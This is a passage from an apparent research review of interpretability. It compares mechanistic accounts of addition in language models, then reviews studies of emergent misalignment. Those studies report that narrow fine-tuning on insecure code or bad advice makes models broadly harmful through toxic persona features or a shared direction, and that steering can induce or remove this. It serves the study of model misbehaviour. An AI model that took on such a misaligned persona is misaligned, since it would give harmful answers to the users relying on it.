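Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the activity for the numbers 0 to 99 closely fits a combination of a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalized **helix**, and propose that the models add by rotation, like the clock algorithm in small networks:

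circle of 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5  
circle of 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95

The circle of 10 gives the last digit. The circle of 100 distinguishes 95 from 85, and the line distinguishes it from 195.

To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the model's real activity and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect, so the result isn't explained by a helix being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing all the activity at that layer.

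The third account comes from researchers at Anthropic, who in 2025 used learned features to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to features for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

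Their dictionary of features reproduced the model's MLP outputs with an error of about 22%, so the researchers checked the paths by editing the original model. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6 of 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers that end in 9. The size estimate hardly changed. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9 of 59, it answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

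### What the accounts have in common

Much of the difference between the algorithm and the heuristics is one of grain, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes them as opposing views. A number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit. A neuron for odd sums and a neuron for multiples of 5 can therefore together determine the last digit of 36 + 59, as Haiku's last-digit path does, and so can the circles of 2 and 5. The circle of 100 and the line correspond to the size estimate.

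If both numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 99, their sum has about 7.4 bits of entropy. The last digit accounts for 3.3 of these, with 1 bit for whether the sum is odd or even and 2.3 for its remainder after division by 5. An account of the last-digit path is therefore enough to explain why the answer ends in 5, but it omits about 4 bits needed to explain why the answer is 95.

Other studies found similar links between neurons and digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the circuit for the last digit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the circuit for the hundreds digit. Arora and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of features the Anthropic researchers had described, and found single neurons for the last digit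 and the tens digit of the sum.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closest to combining the accounts. Using distributed alignment search, they found that Llama 3.1 8B combines the two numbers at layer 18. They then identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write to the directions carrying the sum. The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases.

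Individually, each of these neurons looks like a heuristic. But the vectors that a group adds to the residual stream combine into a single vector that points to the answer's position on the corresponding circle. Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP left it at 86%. This is much stronger evidence than there is for the supposed carry variable in the same model, since removing that variable hardly affected addition.

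The model also uses the 28 neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activity from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model output the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches.

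Even this small set can be described at two grains. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that "the addition circuit" is several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own. The finer description helps explain errors. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved to neighboring answers. A reader who knew only that the 28 neurons add could not have predicted this.

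### Where they still conflict

The accounts differ on how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses a trigonometric identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they could not isolate this step. The Anthropic researchers describe a memorized table instead. A table can have separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, even though both sums end in 5. A rotation treats them alike.

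Llama could do either, because each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two quantities. In questions about hours, Feucht and colleagues found a neuron in which one quantity responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, and the other to numbers of added hours that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This neuron resembles a table entry, but for plain addition, both quantities depended on both numbers in all 28 neurons. GPT-J's MLPs have no such multiplication, so its method may be different. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, and thought Llama probably used a modified algorithm.

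A model can represent numbers on circles without adding them by rotation. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters after further training on arithmetic. The last digit of each number being added could be read from the model's activity, but the last digit of their sum was nearly absent.

It is also unclear whether periodic patterns fully explain how GPT-J adds. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the model's important neurons with fitted waves, it kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Rules that are not periodic, such as "the sum begins with 9", might account for some of the remaining performance.

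### How widely the accounts hold

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same heuristic neurons for equations, Python code and word problems. Many of the most important neurons were the same across formats. When Llama 3 8B got an addition right in one format and wrong in another, they patched the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors. However, these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already forming, so the patch may have just copied over a finished answer.

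The neurons' roles were less consistent, with only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons matching exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. The claim that a neuron matters for addition is therefore more stable than the claim that it follows a particular rule.

None of these accounts covers long numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it reaches the columns that produce it. The paper proposes that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" and rounds it down. If the model added 36 and 59 this way, the potential at the tens digit would be (6 + 9)/10 = 1.5, giving a carry of 1. When the potential is close to a whole number, a little noise can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one.

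GPT-J makes a similar mistake on two-digit problems. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too high or too low. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that carrying was the cause, and attributed the errors to the way later layers convert the helix into an answer. The same kind of error may therefore need different explanations in the two models.

| Account | What it explains | What changes the answer | Where it holds | What else the intervention affects |
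|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons | Why the right number gets the highest score | Switching off the neurons whose rules apply | Four models, four operations; three formats in Llama | Other operations, since about 55% of each operation's neurons are shared |
| Helix and rotation | How the model represents the numbers and their sum | Patching in the helix or removing it | Three models, less clearly in Llama; numbers below 100 | Probably subtraction, multiplication and division, which also use the helix |
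| Parallel paths | Why Haiku answers 95 | Suppressing a last-digit feature | One model; also tables and journal citations | Predicted publication years |
| 28 shared neurons | How Llama combines two quantities | Switching off the neurons | One model; numbers up to 100, months, weekdays, hours | Answers about dates and times |

### A verdict on addition

These accounts mostly answer different questions. The helix describes what the model represents, the neurons show which parts produce it, and the two paths show where each piece of information comes from. The claim that a model has no single algorithm does conflict with the claim that it uses a clock, but the disagreement has narrowed to how the model combines the numbers and how much non-periodic rules contribute.

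No account is best on every criterion. The heuristics account has the most evidence of stability across models. The 28-neuron account covers more tasks, but only in Llama. Keeping only these neurons caused errors mostly when both numbers were large, which suggests that the search missed neurons with longer periods. The Haiku study gives the clearest example of fine-grained influence. Changing one feature produced a specific wrong answer, although the matching prediction for the other digit was off by one.

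None of the accounts matches parts of the model one-to-one with behaviors. Parts that help with addition in one setting usually help in others, as we would expect if the model has a general method. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities mostly intact, so the neurons may be specific to arithmetic as a whole.

Comparing the studies' scores doesn't show which explanation is better either, because each study measures something different. Nikankin and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.96 for their circuit of heads and MLPs, based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. That ratio would be 0.95 if the correct answer had a logit of 19 and a wrong answer had the highest, 20, even though the model would answer incorrectly. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure changes in logits, and Feucht and colleagues count correct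 answers. Even Llama 3.1 8B's starting accuracy is 98% in one study and 95% in another, because they used different prompts and slightly different ranges of numbers.

To test whether Llama adds with a table or a rotation, researchers could disable the parts of the model that respond to 6 + 9 and then test it on 7 + 8. If the model uses a table, its accuracy on 7 + 8 should change little. If it uses a rotation, accuracy should fall by a similar amount on problems whose answers end in 5. Using the same prompts as the neuron and helix experiments would also make the scores comparable.

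### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called **emergent misalignment**. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from incorrect examples in many other domains. It also reports the effect in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

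According to this study, the bad examples activate features that represent misaligned personas. The most influential one represents a "toxic persona". Steering a model toward this feature makes the model more misaligned, and steering it away makes it less so. The feature also helps distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of their answers reveal a problem.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters used in jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models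 almost back to normal.

### One shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad examples converge on nearly the same direction of activity. To find such a direction, researchers average a misaligned model's activity over its misaligned answers and subtract the average over its aligned ones. If d is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, they can remove it from any state h:

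h′ = h − (h · d) d

This account explains why such different training sets have similar results, which a single persona feature need not explain. If it is right, the shared direction is like the death of light-sensitive cells in retinitis pigmentosa, an effect that many different mutations can produce.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found an exception. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction made that model less misaligned, but removing the code model's direction from it made it more misaligned. One possible reason is that removing a direction also deletes activity pointing the opposite way, which may have been holding misalignment back. Whatever the cause, the models that show the effect do not all share the same direction.

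A direction extracted from a misaligned model might also be a by-product of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore looked for a set of persona directions before any harmful training. Its tests compare these directions with random sets of the same size, and are also meant to separate persona from writing style, which was hard to do in earlier work on activity. The random sets matter because, if features overlap, editing almost any large set of directions could affect harmful behavior.

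### Explanations from the training data

Other researchers ask which training examples are responsible. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks examples by how much they contribute to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, then checks the ranking by removing the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retraining the model. Experiments on four data sets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, show that examples in the same category can contribute very different amounts. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that the most harmful examples differ from one model to another.

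The form of the examples matters as well as their content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, switching the format between a request for advice and a coding task, in either direction, significantly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. Vetter and colleagues traced persona features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. But whether those features led to misaligned behavior seemed to depend on a question-and-answer structure or on phrasing typical of language models, according to the summary of their results in *Follow the Gradient* (2026).

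*Follow the Gradient* tests whether the gradients for insecure-code examples point in similar directions to those for harmful answers. A gradient here is the small change to a model's weights that would make a given output more likely. The comparison could help explain how training on insecure code affects harmful answers, which neither a list of influential examples nor a persona feature describes.

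It also describes 2026 research on why training makes a model misaligned broadly rather than only on the trained task. According to that research, the broad solution has a lower training error and is more stable than the narrow one. This explanation contrasts two possible results of training, whereas the persona account mainly contrasts a harmful answer with a harmless one.

| Account | What it explains | What changes the behavior | Where it holds | What else the intervention may affect |
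|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona features | Why a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers | Steering single features up or down | Many kinds of training data; OpenAI's study and four open-weight models | Writing style, which can be entangled with persona |
| Shared direction | Why different training sets have similar results | Adding or removing the direction | Several separately trained models, but not both Olmo models | Removing another model's direction can increase misalignment |
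| Training examples | Why some examples or data sets do more harm | Removing or reformatting examples and retraining | Several data sets; the worst examples vary by model | Possibly the narrow skill that the examples teach |

### A verdict on emergent misalignment

The training-data account is compatible with the other two. Training examples change the weights, the weights change the model's activity, and that activity produces harmful answers. The training-data account helps someone choosing a data set decide which examples to remove, but someone already running a misaligned model needs to know what to change inside it.

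The persona features and the shared direction are closer rivals because both describe activity in the trained model, but they could still be compatible. If the features for toxicity and sarcasm both push activity along the shared direction, the direction is a coarser variable that combines them. The direction might be enough to explain whether an answer is harmful, but we would probably need the separate features to explain whether it is sarcastic or manipulative.

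Persona features currently have the better evidence of stability across models. The Olmo result is evidence against a direction that transfers everywhere, but it comes from one original model and one pair of data sets, so directions may still transfer in other cases. Nobody can yet rank the two on proportionality, because a large steering effect does not show which differences in activity can be ignored. To compare them on one-to-one specificity, researchers would need to measure changes in tone and unrelated abilities at the same steering strength. The data account is the most useful guide to preventing the problem, but a list of harmful examples made for one model may not work for another.

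The 62% rate is the highest from steering single features, and such rates depend on the steering strength, the questions and the grader. Retraining after removing examples is a different intervention, and *Concept Influence* measures traits instead of one general rate of misalignment, so 62% is not a benchmark for the other accounts.

A better comparison would start with several copies of one model, each fine-tuned on different bad examples. Researchers could hold each copy's position along the shared direction fixed while changing the mixture of persona features. If the rate of harmful answers stayed the same, the mixture would be irrelevant to that rate given that position, and the coarser account would be sufficient; otherwise, the account would need the separate features. Researchers should repeat the test on all the copies and compare the results with the effects of random changes of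 the same size.

That experiment would still depend on the assumption that the model's personas remain distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep them apart. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while training it to answer questionnaires in character the way the original model would. If the assistant still becomes harmful while its other characters remain distinct, the collapse is not necessary for emergent misalignment.
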